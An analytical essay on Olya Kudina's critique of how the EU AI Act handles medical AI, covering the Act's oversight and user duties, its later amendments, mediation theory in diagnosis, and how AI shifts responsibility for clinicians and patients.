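# Olya Kudina on Regulating AI in Health Care and Informed User Engagement

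## The 2021 article and the law it criticised

Olya Kudina is a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands who studies how technologies change people's values. In June 2021, two months after the European Commission proposed the EU-wide Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), she published *Regulating AI in Health Care*, a short policy piece on what the law would mean for medicine. Kudina (2021) called the proposed law welcome and ambitious but objected that it underestimated the responsibilities it placed on individual users.

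*Regulating AI in Health Care* appeared online on 22 June 2021 and in print in the September–October issue of the Hastings Center Report, a bioethics journal (volume 51, number 5, pages 6–7). Kudina argued that the proposal bypassed three challenges. The first was diagnosis, where people and AI can work together well only if people acknowledge that the system mediates the process, helping to shape what they see and conclude, and enter into a "diagnostic dialogue" with it. The second was that this mediating role changes what responsibility means, because clinicians and patients take on wider duties, workflows shift and new medical norms emerge. The third was media literacy, or whether people can get the knowledge they need and make informed choices about how they deal with AI.

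Her career helps explain the angle. According to *Olya Kudina*, a profile by 4TU, the federation of Dutch technical universities, she took her doctorate at the University of Twente in 2019 and has also worked in diplomacy, government and data protection. She studies what people do with technologies, such as voice assistants in the home, and how the meaning of values such as privacy or courtesy shifts as they use them. Since March 2024 she has been a member of De Jonge Akademie, the Dutch academy for younger scholars, where she works on AI and democracy.

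### The Commission's proposal

Kudina starts from the use of AI, while the European Commission's *Laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence (Artificial Intelligence Act)*, dated 21 April 2021, starts from the product. Its main legal basis is the EU's power to build a single market, and it works much like European safety law for toys or lifts. A company shows that its system meets common requirements, affixes the CE mark and may then sell the system in every member state.

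The Commission proposed stricter rules for systems that posed greater risks. It would ban a few practices, including social scoring by public authorities and harmful manipulation through subliminal techniques. Chatbots and deepfakes would have to be disclosed as such. For most other systems, the Commission only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. Most of the text concerns high-risk systems, which companies could sell only after meeting a long list of conditions.

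Medical AI counted as high-risk mainly through existing device law. Under Article 6, a system was high-risk if it was a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by one of the EU laws listed in an annex, and if that law required an outside body to assess the product before sale. The annex included the EU regulations on medical devices and on in vitro diagnostics (tests on samples such as blood).

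*Interpreting the EU Artificial Intelligence Act for the Health Sector* (van Oirschot and Ooms, 2022), a report from the non-profit Health Action International, explains what this meant in practice. Manufacturers assess devices in the lowest class, Class I, themselves, so AI in that class was not classed as high-risk. From Class IIa upward, an outside assessor, known as a notified body, takes part, so AI in those classes was high-risk. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in Class IIa and moves up to IIb or III if those decisions could cause serious harm or death. An app that estimates the risk from a skin lesion was therefore high-risk, but a program that predicts which heart patients will return to hospital within 30 days, so that managers can plan intensive-care capacity, probably was not. An app that tracks ovulation could be either, depending on whether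 its maker meant it to help people conceive or to prevent pregnancy.

Under Article 43 of the Commission's proposal, the notified body that already assessed a medical device would check the AI requirements in the same procedure. The provider would be responsible for passing this conformity assessment. A provider is the person or body that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. Providers would have to manage risks, control the quality of training data, write technical documentation, build in automatic logs and reach a suitable level of accuracy. These are technical requirements, and an assessor can verify most of them before any clinician has used the system on a patient.

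Articles 13 and 14 concerned the people who would use the systems. Article 13 required systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers also had to supply instructions covering the system's intended purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks, and its performance for the groups of people on whom it was meant to be used.

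Article 14 required human oversight of high-risk systems. The provider had to build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the user to put in place. These had to let overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations, monitor its operation, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and halt the system with a stop button or something similar. They also had to let overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it. The Act as adopted in 2024 keeps both articles in substance, but it asks that overseers "properly" understand the relevant capacities and limitations, which is a slightly easier standard to meet.

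Article 29 set out a shorter list of duties for users. They had to follow the instructions, make sure any input data under their control suited the system's purpose, monitor its operation and keep its logs. If they had reason to think the system presented a risk, they had to suspend it and tell the provider or distributor. The article also preserved users' discretion in organising their own resources and activities to carry out the oversight measures, which is important to Kudina's criticism.

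### Who counted as a user

The proposal defined "user" more narrowly than ordinary speech does. Under Article 3, a user was any person or body "using an AI system under its authority", except in personal, non-professional activity. A hospital that ran diagnostic software was a user in this sense, and so was a general practitioner who bought a tool for her own practice. A radiologist employed by the hospital was a harder case, because she worked with the system but the hospital had authority over it. The proposal covered her mainly as one of the people to whom the hospital assigned oversight. A patient whose scan was analysed by the software was not a user, and a patient who checked a mole with an app at home fell under the exclusion for personal activity. Van Oirschot and Ooms likewise took "users" to mean the institutions that use a system.

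Kudina wrote of individual users and the duties of clinicians and patients, so her users and the Commission's are mostly different people. The proposal placed no responsibilities on patients, but it could still underestimate those responsibilities, because a law can leave work to people without naming them. Even when a hospital has followed the instructions for use, a clinician still has to decide whether to believe the output, and the patient has to decide whether to accept a treatment based on it.

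The adopted Act replaced "user" with "deployer", which at least ends the confusion over terms. The definition stayed the same and still excludes private use, as the European Commission's *Recital 13* confirms in the online edition of the Act.

### The argument in steps

Set out as premises and a conclusion, Kudina's argument runs like this:

1. Whether AI in medicine is safe and useful depends partly on what clinicians and patients do with it.
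2. AI changes what they have to do. They must interpret its output in dialogue with it, carry wider duties and make informed choices about relying on it.
3. The proposed AI Act does not equip them for this.
4. Requirements on the AI system alone are therefore not enough.

The conclusion in line 4 is an interpretation of Kudina's abstract, not a quotation. She closed with the milder claim that an effective partnership between people and AI requires embracing the complexity of how people actually use it. That claim doesn't specify a remedy, which could equally be a different law, better training in medical schools or new guidance from professional bodies.

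The Commission had already conceded that safety depends partly on use. It justified the duties it proposed for users by citing the possible risks of using AI systems and the need to monitor their performance in real settings. Only evidence from medical practice can settle whether AI changes the work of clinicians and patients, but whether the proposal equipped them can largely be judged against the legal articles above.

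### Did the proposal equip its users?

Article 14 counts against Kudina here because it shows that the Commission had considered users. The Commission named the problem of people over-relying on machines and required providers to address it. Under Article 9, providers reducing risks also had to consider the knowledge, experience and training they could expect of the user, and the environment in which the system would operate. Where appropriate, they had to provide training. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, oversight measures should also guarantee that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority.

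They treated the user's competence largely as something a provider could design for. Suppose a hospital installs software that flags suspicious skin lesions. The manufacturer can warn about automation bias, display a confidence score next to each result and run an afternoon of training. But it cannot decide how many minutes a dermatologist has for each patient, whether a junior doctor may overrule the software without asking a superior, or whether anyone reviews the cases in which doctor and software disagreed. Article 29 left those decisions to the hospital's discretion. The recital on competence and authority does not change this, because recitals guide the interpretation of EU law but create no duties by themselves.

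Being aware of a bias is also different from being able to resist it. A doctor may know that people trust machines too much and still have no way to tell whether she is trusting one too much on a particular image.

Article 14 offered patients less. It protected them only if the overseers did their job, and it gave them no information that would help them question a result or refuse to rely on it. Elsewhere, the proposal required that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, but when software analyses a patient's scan in the background, the patient is not interacting with it in any obvious sense.

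A weaker version of Kudina's claim about the proposal therefore holds. The Commission laid some of the groundwork for professionals to use AI competently but did not oblige hospitals to ensure that they could, and it did very little to prepare patients. The EU has limited powers over health care, and Article 29 left users' other duties under national law untouched, which fairly excuses some of these omissions. As a result, whether a clinician gets the training and time she needs depends on her country, profession and employer.

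### The complaint that health was missing

In *Conspicuous by its absence*, published in BMJ Opinion in July 2021, another critic, Hannah van Kolfschooten, observed that the Commission's proposal listed education and law enforcement as high-risk areas but left out health care. Van Kolfschooten, who researches patients' rights at the University of Amsterdam, thought the Commission had assumed that device law would catch every use of AI in health. But device law covers only software with an intended medical purpose, which leaves out many fitness apps, apps that track medication and the administrative systems that doctors use. Her most telling example was the pregnancy app, which gives AI-generated recommendations likely to influence a woman's reproductive health and handles very sensitive data, yet would not have counted as high-risk.

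She attributed the omission to the draft's focus on companies, and said the draft gave "end users" no resources to protect themselves against harm. She proposed adding health care to the list and giving the people affected enforceable rights, as EU data protection law does.

The gap in scope was real, but parts of this criticism need qualifying. The list did contain one health-related entry, for systems that dispatch emergency services, including medical aid. Her remark that companies could assess their own conformity does not hold for devices of Class IIa and above, which a notified body would check.

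Kudina's gap is different, because her objection applies fully to systems that the proposal did cover. If the Commission had added pregnancy apps to the list, their makers would have had to comply with Articles 13 and 14, but a woman using one at home would still not have been a "user" in the legal sense. Conversely, better training for radiologists would not help her. The two critics are most alike in their concern for the person ultimately affected, whom van Kolfschooten wanted to protect with rights and Kudina wanted to see informed.

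Van Oirschot and Ooms were closer to Kudina on hospitals. They called the obligations on users "too limited" and wanted institutions to assess the impact of a system in the setting where they use it, arguing that risk depends more on context than on the manufacturer's stated purpose. This would have placed a duty on hospitals, which Article 29 left free to arrange matters as they liked.

### The law since 2021

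The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 as Regulation 2024/1689. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the law, still describes four levels of risk and lists AI in robot-assisted surgery as a high-risk example. The law also kept its link to device law, and the relevant product laws are now in Annex I. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, expanded deployers' duties and introduced a duty concerning AI literacy.

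Most of the high-risk rules have yet to take effect. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to simplify the Act and postpone parts of it. Parliament approved the changes in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's press release *AI Act* (2026). The Council approved them later that month, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026).

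The amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 in the listed areas, such as education and employment. For products under the laws in Annex I, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal that Kudina criticised.

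Even that date may not apply to medicine. The amendments moved machinery into a part of Annex I where some of the Act's obligations no longer apply directly, and the Commission must write separate safety rules for machinery. The amendments also let the Commission limit the Act's application where sector laws already contain specific rules for AI.

A separate revision of medical device law, which the Commission published on 16 December 2025 (Trevino, *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*), could go further. In September 2026 the TÜV-Verband, the association of German testing companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act. The association has a stake in this, since some of its members assess devices for a living. If devices were treated like machinery, the requirements in Articles 13 and 14 would bind their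 makers only as far as device law adopted them.

On 25 November 2026, Redacción Médica reported in *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* that Parliament would vote on the revision in December. As of 5 December 2026, the revision was not law, and 2 August 2028 remained the date for AI in medical devices.

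## AI as a mediator in diagnosis

Diagnosis was the first of the three challenges Kudina thought the AI Act bypassed. Five months before her article, she and Bas de Boer, a philosopher at the University of Twente, had published a fuller account of AI in diagnosis, *Co-designing diagnosis* (2021). They argued that machine-learning systems become part of how doctors interpret a patient. They wanted doctors to treat such a system as a partner in a dialogue, with leanings of its own, and not to act on its suggestions straight away.

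### What mediation means

Technological mediation is the view that technologies help shape what people perceive, do and value. It belongs to postphenomenology, a school in the philosophy of technology that studies how people relate to the world through the things they use. The school's leading figures are Don Ihde and Peter-Paul Verbeek. Kudina (2023), in *Moral Hermeneutics and Technology*, cites Verbeek's example of prenatal ultrasound. How the fetus appears on the screen affects how parents think about its future and what they feel responsible for, even though the machine makes no decisions for them.

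Mediation theorists argue that a ranked or colour-coded list of diagnoses already steers the doctor's attention, so they reject the view that medical AI is a tool like a thermometer, which supplies a reading that the doctor alone interprets. They also argue that the list's effect depends on who reads it, with what training and in what kind of hospital, so they reject the view that the system's answer should stand once it is more accurate than the doctor. Kudina accordingly denies that technologies are moral agents in their own right and locates agency in people and technologies together.

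Kudina holds that technologies in use mediate people's engagement with the world all the time, so finding that AI influences doctors does little to confirm the theory. A hospital also cannot learn from the theory alone whether a given influence is good for patients. To find out, it needs experiments and an account of what good diagnosis is.

### Diagnosis as interpretation

Kudina and de Boer take their account of diagnosis from the philosopher Drew Leder, who in 1990 described diagnosis as hermeneutic, meaning that it works like interpreting a text. A doctor reads four "texts" together. The experiential text is the patient's bodily signals, and the narrative text is the patient's story combined with the doctor's hypotheses. The physical text is the record of the examination, and the instrumental text is the graphs and numbers that devices produce. The doctor moves back and forth between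 these texts. For example, she may return to the patient's story after seeing a strange laboratory value, and a detail in the story may change how she interprets the value.

Kudina and de Boer then draw on the German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that people always bring some prior understanding to what they interpret. He called this bias, in an older, neutral sense of the word. A doctor needs it to know where to look, but it will also make her miss things. Kudina and de Boer illustrate this with an experiment in which 24 radiologists searched lung scans for nodules. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla, and 83% of the radiologists did not notice it, although most of those who missed it had looked straight at it. Gadamer thought people could never fully shed such expectations, but could become aware of them and test them against the case.

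The AI system then adds another interpretation of the patient, because its design and training data determine which diagnoses it can give and which it tends to favour. Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, reflected American prescribing habits that did not match those in Taiwan. A doctor who knows this can treat its suggestions as an American second opinion, compare them with her own leanings and ask colleagues about theirs.

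Kudina and de Boer call the result a triad of doctor, patient and system. They worry that it could shrink to a dyad, because the system represents the patient as data and leaves out whatever nobody has recorded. Patients would then have to speak up about their history and circumstances, which not all of them can do, and the doctor would have to draw this information out of them. Bergamin and Roeser (2025), in *Technological mediation of emotional practices*, object that mediation theorists have so far overlooked moral emotions. That omission matters in a consultation because a patient who sees the word "melanoma" on a screen may stop taking in anything the doctor says.

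This account is weak where it uses "bias" both for the prior understanding every interpreter needs and for systematic errors that affect particular groups, which are a defect. Kudina and de Boer mention such errors in systems that perform poorly for younger black women because the data came mostly from white men. They are right that nobody can remove every leaning from a system, but developers can measure and reduce these errors. Conversation at the bedside is a poor substitute for that work, since a dermatologist who has rarely seen melanoma on dark skin will not notice that the software has the same gap.

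### The evidence from skin cancer

The paper draws most of its empirical evidence from a single study. Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020), in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, recruited 302 people from 41 countries, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each sorted images of pigmented skin lesions into seven diagnoses, first unaided and then with one of four kinds of support. Three kinds came from the same neural network: a probability for each of the seven diagnoses, a single probability that the lesion was malignant, or a set of similar images with known diagnoses. The fourth showed how often earlier human raters had chosen each diagnosis.

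Accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when raters saw the seven AI probabilities, but did not improve when they saw the single probability of malignancy or the similar images. This is better evidence for mediation than anything Kudina and de Boer draw from the study, because the network was the same in all three cases and only the presentation differed. But the results also count against their argument. The similar images required the most interpretation, since the doctor had to work out a diagnosis by comparison. Raters spent an average of 16.5 seconds on them, against 4.6 seconds with the seven probabilities, and tended to ignore them as the test went on.

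The participants interpreted the numbers actively. When raters switched between a benign and a malignant diagnosis after seeing the probability of malignancy, their average threshold was below 25%, not 50%, although nobody had told them to use a low threshold. They seem to have allowed for the fact that missing a cancer is worse than removing a harmless mole. Viewing AI as a mere reporting tool leaves this kind of judgement to the doctor, while viewing it as a decider omits the judgement altogether.

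Kudina and de Boer misreport two of the results. They write that AI suggestions improved the accuracy of less experienced doctors by 26%, but that figure is how often the least experienced raters changed their initial diagnosis, compared with 14.7% for experts. They also say that a teaching experiment involved medical residents, but the participants were 189 fourth-year students with no previous knowledge of skin cancer detection.

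The teaching experiment is still the most interesting part of the study for their purposes. Tschandl and colleagues mapped which areas of an image contributed most to the network's predictions. The skin around the lesion contributed more for actinic keratosis, a growth caused by sun damage, than for other diagnoses. The researchers suspected that people concentrate on the lesion and miss the damaged skin around it. After a half-hour introduction, students diagnosed 25 images, heard a lecturer explain the clue in the surrounding skin, and took the test again. Their accuracy rose from 32.5% to 47.3% on actinic keratoses and from 55.2% to 59.1% across all diagnoses.

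So people can learn from a machine to see something they had overlooked, much as Kudina and de Boer say. But the students never used the system. Researchers interpreted its output without time pressure, and a lecturer then told the students the clue. Only six of the images showed actinic keratoses, and no comparison group repeated the test without hearing the clue, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

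Tschandl and colleagues also tested what happens when the system is wrong. For 155 raters, they altered some of the output so that a random incorrect diagnosis came first. Raters gained a median of 9.5 percentage points with correct support but lost a median of 6.3 points with incorrect support, and experts were susceptible too. Kudina and de Boer acknowledge this danger and conclude that doctors should weigh a system's suggestions together.

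### The South Korean panels

Kudina and de Boer's model for this comes from South Korea, where several hospitals began using machine-learning advice in cancer care in 2016. They describe a team of at least five senior and junior doctors who compared the system's options with their own and reached a joint decision. The options appeared on a large screen that everyone could see. Junior doctors could question both the system's recommendation and their seniors' hypotheses, which made the discussion less hierarchical.

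The panels show that hospitals can organise a dialogue of this kind, but not that it leads to better diagnoses. Kudina and de Boer rely on two press reports from 2017 and give no figures for accuracy or patients' outcomes. A hospital might justify assigning five doctors to a difficult cancer case, but would struggle to justify it for every mole.

For numerical support, they again cite the skin-cancer study, in which groups of people combined with AI did better than individuals or AI alone. Tschandl and colleagues formed each group by drawing three to five individual ratings of an image at random, counting them as votes and averaging the result with the network's probabilities. The raters never discussed the image, so the result supports collecting several independent opinions but doesn't show whether discussing them helps.

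### An invented consultation

In a hypothetical case, a 62-year-old man shows a dermatologist a brown patch on his back. She thinks it is a seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth common in older people, but her software ranks melanoma first at 55% and a benign keratosis second at 35%.

If the software is a tool that only reports, she should treat the 55% like a laboratory result. She should check that the photograph is in focus, look up how often the software is wrong about such lesions, and add the figure to her other findings. If the software is a machine that decides, and tests have shown it to be more accurate than dermatologists, she should arrange to have the patch removed regardless of her own impression.

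On the mediation view, the doctor should consider what information the software had. It had a photograph, but not the patient's statement that the patch has looked the same for ten years, or the dozen similar patches elsewhere on his back. She should question her own judgment just as much, because she may have called the patch harmless only because the last 20 she saw were harmless. Then she looks again, questions the patient further and perhaps shows the lesion to a colleague. If doubt remains, she takes a biopsy.

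All three views could lead to that biopsy, since a small scar is much less harmful than a missed melanoma. They differ more if the doctor suspects melanoma and the software ranks a benign growth first. A doctor who sees the machine as the decider would send the man home. A doctor who treats the software as one interpreter among several would still want the biopsy, and so would most doctors who see it as a fallible instrument.

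They differ again when doctor and software agree that the patch is harmless. Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026), in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, warn of "false confirmation", in which both are wrong and the agreement makes the doctor more confident in her mistake. If AI shapes what doctors see, agreement deserves some scrutiny as well. In a busy clinic nobody could scrutinize every such agreement, and the mediation view gives no rule for choosing which ones to examine.

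Pozzi and colleagues reject any standard rule for disagreements between a doctor and an AI system, whether the rule is to defer to the system, overrule it or call in a second doctor. In their hypothetical case, a system recommends a full dose of blood thinners for a small clot in the lung, while the doctor prefers to monitor the patient, who has bled before. Because of the disagreement, the doctor might settle on a short course. They argue that such disagreements can reveal differences in evidence, in the weighing of risks or in values. Their solution suits treatments whose dose or duration can be adjusted. The dermatologist has less room for compromise, because she either takes the biopsy now or waits, and waiting is dangerous if the software is right.

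The skin-cancer study gives some idea of what she would do. Raters who kept a diagnosis that differed from the network's first choice had usually picked its second or third. They were more likely to switch when the gap in probability was large. With the same patient, she might well keep her diagnosis if the network gave its first choice 55% and hers 35%, but she would be more likely to abandon it if the split were 90% to 2%.

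### Can there be a dialogue with a system that gives no reasons?

Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens discussed nearly the same situation in 2020, in which a dermatologist and an algorithm disagree with similar confidence. They argued that doctors who disagree can exchange reasons, which tends to improve the diagnosis, but that if an algorithm cannot explain its inferences, the doctor cannot judge how much weight to give its diagnosis. They thought that deferring to the algorithm might still seem reasonable, especially for a novice, but that it lacked proper justification.

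Kudina and de Boer answer that this objection oversimplifies expertise. Grote and Berens treat a diagnosis as a logical argument that an expert could set out, but much of what doctors know is tacit. Human judgement is therefore opaque too, and it would be unfair to demand full transparency only from machines. Kudina and de Boer accept Grote and Berens's proposal that doctors consult panels of peers when such systems are involved.

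The reply meets the demand for complete reasons but does not justify the word "dialogue". A colleague who cannot fully explain her hunch can still answer a question, such as whether she noticed the uneven border, and can change her mind on hearing that the patch is ten years old. An image classifier given the same photograph returns the same scores. Using Leder's model, Kudina and de Boer can fairly say that the doctor questions the output as a reader questions a text. The reader gets no answer but may come to understand the matter differently. The actual conversation is between the doctor, her colleagues and the patient.

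Chatbots can now answer follow-up questions, which makes them more like partners in the ordinary sense. But Pozzi and colleagues cite research suggesting that explanations of AI output may not improve users' understanding and can give them a false sense of justification.

The philosopher Alex John London raises a different challenge, doubting that doctors need reasons from the machine at all. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), he points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. He argues that where medicine's understanding of causes is incomplete, verifying that a method is accurate can matter more than explaining how it works. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, describes this as an argument from consistency, according to which medicine should hold AI to the same standards of evidence as its other interventions.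 Durán and Jongsma, in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), likewise base trust on indicators of a system's reliability.

Kudina and de Boer agree with London that critics ask for more transparency than people can offer. They disagree with him about what is left for the doctor to do once tests have established a system's accuracy. Their best answer is that accuracy depends on the setting, so someone has to notice when a case falls outside the conditions of the test. When Tschandl and colleagues ran their network on photographs that patients had taken of their own skin, the share of correct specific diagnoses fell from 76.2% to 53.9%.

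It is less certain that doctors would notice, given how readily the altered probabilities misled experts. Those experts saw only an image and could not question a patient or consult a colleague, so the experiment does not show whether the full triad would have protected them. Until someone shows that it does, London is more persuasive in arguing that a hospital should first demand evidence of accuracy in its own setting.

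### Doctors, AI and the two together

Kudina and de Boer present collaboration as the alternative to competition between doctors and machines. But even if AI inevitably influences diagnosis, a doctor working with AI will not necessarily do better than AI alone. Researchers distinguish augmentation, where people with AI outperform people without it, from synergy, where the combination also outperforms AI alone.

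Tschandl and colleagues found that doctors were clearly more accurate with AI support than without it. They also wrote that good support improved accuracy over that of AI or physicians alone, but their figures do not show this for individual doctors. Each batch of images contained equal numbers of the seven diagnoses, so the average rater's 77.0% accuracy with support should be compared with the network's average success rate across the seven, which was 77.7%. Experts gained nothing from support when they were confident, which the researchers inferred from quick answers.

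Synergy appeared only when the researchers pooled opinions. Single raters were right 64.8% of the time, simulated groups 73.7%, and the network 76.9%. The groups and the network together reached 81.0%. If averaging can improve accuracy this much without conversation, advocates of dialogue need to show that dialogue adds something more.

A doctor may improve on the network's diagnosis by using information that a photograph leaves out. In a smaller part of the study, eight dermatologists and three residents reassessed lesions they had earlier examined in person, without being told they had seen them before, using images, basic facts about the patient and the network's probabilities. Their correct diagnoses rose from 55.6% to 75.0%. For benign lesions, they changed 7 of 45 decisions from removal to monitoring, with no matching increase in mistaken changes for malignant ones. The result supports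 using AI as a second opinion, but it does not isolate the doctor's contribution, let alone that of the patient's story.

Later research still relies largely on images viewed on a screen. The reader study in *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* tested a newer model with 41 people, but it used the same Viennese online platform and images from the same test set. In *Examining human-AI interaction in real-world healthcare beyond the laboratory*, Wekenborg, Gilbert and Kather (2025) observe that the vast majority of studies of people working with AI take place under laboratory conditions, without the time pressure, distractions and routines of a clinic. A fair test of the triad would compare doctors alone, AI alone and the two together on real patients, whose accounts could change the diagnosis.

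Fieldwork suggests that how well hospital staff and AI work together varies a good deal. In *Redefining intelligence*, the anthropologist van Voorst (2025) studied four hospitals and met a cardiologist whose software marked in red the heart patients to phone that morning. The cardiologist did not always call them, and spoke of negotiating with a "digital colleague" until they reached a sound decision. In another case, staff knew they were formally responsible for overseeing an AI system, but they trusted it naively, understood little of how it worked and had hardly any critical involvement in the outcome.

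## How responsibility changes for clinicians and patients

The second challenge in *Regulating AI in Health Care* is that AI changes what responsibility means. The word can refer to a task, an obligation to give reasons for what one did, or legal liability for harm. Suppose a hospital gives its emergency doctors the task of checking a program's reading of every chest X-ray. A doctor who accepts a reading should be able to explain why if the patient or a colleague asks. If she and the program both miss a collapsed lung, a court may have to decide whether she, the hospital or the manufacturer is liable. She could do the task well and still have no better reason for accepting the reading than the program's good record. The hospital could also have to pay compensation for her mistake.

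### Soft impacts and new norms

Half a year after the article, de Boer and Kudina (2022) gave a fuller account of these changes in *What is morally at stake when using algorithms to make medical diagnoses?* They gathered concerns about machine learning in diagnosis, raised mostly by doctors and computer scientists, and asked what each meant for medical roles and values. They did not interview clinicians or patients, and they proposed that others test their list in focus groups. Their claims about new duties are therefore predictions, some better supported than others.

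The paper borrows the term "soft impacts" from Tsjalling Swierstra and Hedwig te Molder. Soft impacts are a technology's qualitative effects on roles, relations and norms, while hard impacts are measurable, such as a change in the rate of misdiagnosis. For example, a hard impact of an X-ray program might be fewer missed fractures, and a soft impact might be that junior doctors become reluctant to commit to a diagnosis before seeing the program's reading.

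De Boer and Kudina complain that ethical debate treats soft impacts much as the doctrine of double effect treats side effects. Under that doctrine, a good intended result can justify an act despite bad effects that the person foresees but does not intend. They want hospitals and policymakers to give the foreseen changes as much attention as the intended benefits. They add that patients may be harmed if doctors feel pressed to follow the system and begin to doubt their own judgement. This is a good argument for taking soft impacts seriously, but it also blurs the distinction between soft and hard impacts, since researchers can measure whether doctors perform worse.

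De Boer and Kudina explain how norms shift by combining mediation with technomoral change, the process in which moral norms and new technologies change each other over time. The idea draws on the American pragmatist John Dewey. People follow most moral routines without noticing until something new disrupts one and forces them to reconsider it. De Boer and Kudina give the example of a host offering guests a cigarette, which was good manners in the 1960s but might seem inconsiderate today. The example illustrates moral change well but shows little of technology's part in it.

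The two approaches differ in scale. Mediation theorists study how a particular person deals with a technology now, for instance how a coloured box that a program adds to an X-ray draws a doctor's eye. Theorists of technomoral change follow institutions over years and write mainly for policymakers. They might ask whether hospitals will one day consider it careless to read an X-ray without the program. De Boer and Kudina think small shifts in how individuals deal with a technology add up to large shifts in institutions. They do not claim to predict which norms will prevail, so they give legislators a list of things to watch rather than a ready-made rule.

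### What a doctor can be expected to understand

Patients and colleagues expect a doctor to be able to reconstruct how she reached a diagnosis. An opaque AI system can prevent this. De Boer and Kudina distinguish two kinds of opacity.

A system is relatively opaque if its developers understand how it works but its users do not. Training can reduce this kind of opacity. Doctors then have a duty to learn enough to connect the system's workings with their medical knowledge, and developers have a duty to explain how they built it. Developers may find this difficult because they often lack medical training.

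Neural networks are often criticized as inherently opaque, meaning that nobody can trace how they reached a particular result. Training doctors will not make such systems less opaque. De Boer and Kudina conclude that doctors must be able to critically assess an opaque system's diagnoses and avoid relying on it too much. They leave open how to divide responsibility for the outcome and call for new legal norms.

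"Regulating AI in Health Care and Informed User Engagement" says that health professionals must now be able to understand the algorithmic steps that turn data into suggestions. This asks for more than the paper's own distinction allows. If a system is inherently opaque, nobody can understand those steps, and it is unfair to hold doctors to a duty that nobody can fulfil. A more reasonable standard would be to know which patients the developers' data came from, how often the system is wrong, and in what direction it tends to err. Oncologists in Taiwan noticed the American leanings of IBM's Watson because they knew that Taiwanese patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects, and they did not need to trace its calculations.

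### Wider duties for both sides of the desk

Besides the duty to supply what the data leave out, de Boer and Kudina foresee a conflict for doctors between confidentiality and the duty to warn. A system that keeps learning from patient data might indicate that a patient is likely to endanger others, and the doctor would then have to decide whether to disclose this and lose the patient's trust.

De Boer and Kudina are sceptical of some advocates' hope that medical AI will free doctors to spend more time with patients. They point out that new technologies have often removed some chores and added others, and cite the frustration that followed electronic health records. Checking an AI system's output and explaining it to patients also takes time. Whether doctors gain time overall depends partly on whether managers fill the minutes saved with more appointments.

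Patients, in turn, have a duty to speak up. A woman might take her blood-pressure tablets every other day because she cannot afford more. If her record shows only the prescription and the high readings, a program may recommend a stronger drug. She can prevent the mistake by mentioning the cost, but only if she realises it matters.

De Boer and Kudina question whether this empowers patients, as developers say it does. If doctors regard the system's output as objective, they may discount what the patient tells them, and many patients already feel that doctors play down their experience of illness. Speaking up would then be extra work with little effect. It would also be unfair to blame the woman with the tablets for saying nothing. The task belongs more naturally to the doctor, who knows what the software leaves out and can ask about it.

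### What Article 26 demands

The adopted AI Act addresses part of Kudina's complaint about the 2021 proposal. Article 26 requires deployers to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The proposal had mentioned competence and authority only in a non-binding recital. A hospital that makes a junior doctor the overseer but forbids her to overrule the software without asking a superior would now struggle to claim that she has the necessary authority.

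The hospital's other duties mostly carry over from the proposal, with some additions. The hospital must now make sure the input data it controls are sufficiently representative, keep the logs for at least six months and inform staff before introducing the system at their workplace. It must also report risks to the supervisory authority as well as to the provider or distributor. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* confirms that the 2026 amendments left this wording unchanged. The duties do not yet apply to medical devices.

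Article 26 still lets hospitals organise oversight as they like and does not limit how many cases one person may oversee. A hospital could argue that an afternoon's course and a technical helpline count as training and support.

Lawyers and ethicists also disagree about whom these duties bind. Jessen, Bak and colleagues (2025), in *From European Standards to Responsible Use of AI in Clinical Practice*, treat the physician as the deployer. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, a June 2026 article on medical ethics, the deployer is typically the institution, which assigns oversight to the clinician. The second reading fits the Act's definition better for doctors on a hospital's staff. A doctor with her own practice is usually both deployer and overseer, so she has to judge her own competence to oversee the AI.

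An employed doctor has few duties under Article 26. Most of her duties come from her contract, her profession's rules and national law, which the article leaves in place. She still has to justify accepting or rejecting an AI result and explain her reasons to the patient.

The Act also lacks a general requirement, which van Oirschot and Ooms had wanted, that hospitals study a medical device's effects in their own setting. Article 27 requires many deployers to assess the impact on fundamental rights, but only for systems in the listed high-risk areas, so it does not cover AI that is high-risk solely because it is a medical device. *The EU AI Act*, a 2026 compliance guide for healthcare facilities, assigns the assessment to clinical deployers in general without noting this limit. More usefully, it recommends that hospitals set up a multidisciplinary committee to run oversight, because their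 existing governance is often too fragmented.

### Guidance from the profession

Jessen and colleagues conclude that the AI Act is not tailored to health care and that its provisions on deployers are not specific enough. They identify five elements of responsible AI use in medical decision-making and want the medical profession to include them in practical guidance. An expert interviewed in ICT&health's *US medical AI tools can't simply be transplanted to Europe* likewise expects clinical guidelines and professional standards to determine when doctors should rely on AI or challenge it, and how they should discuss it with patients.

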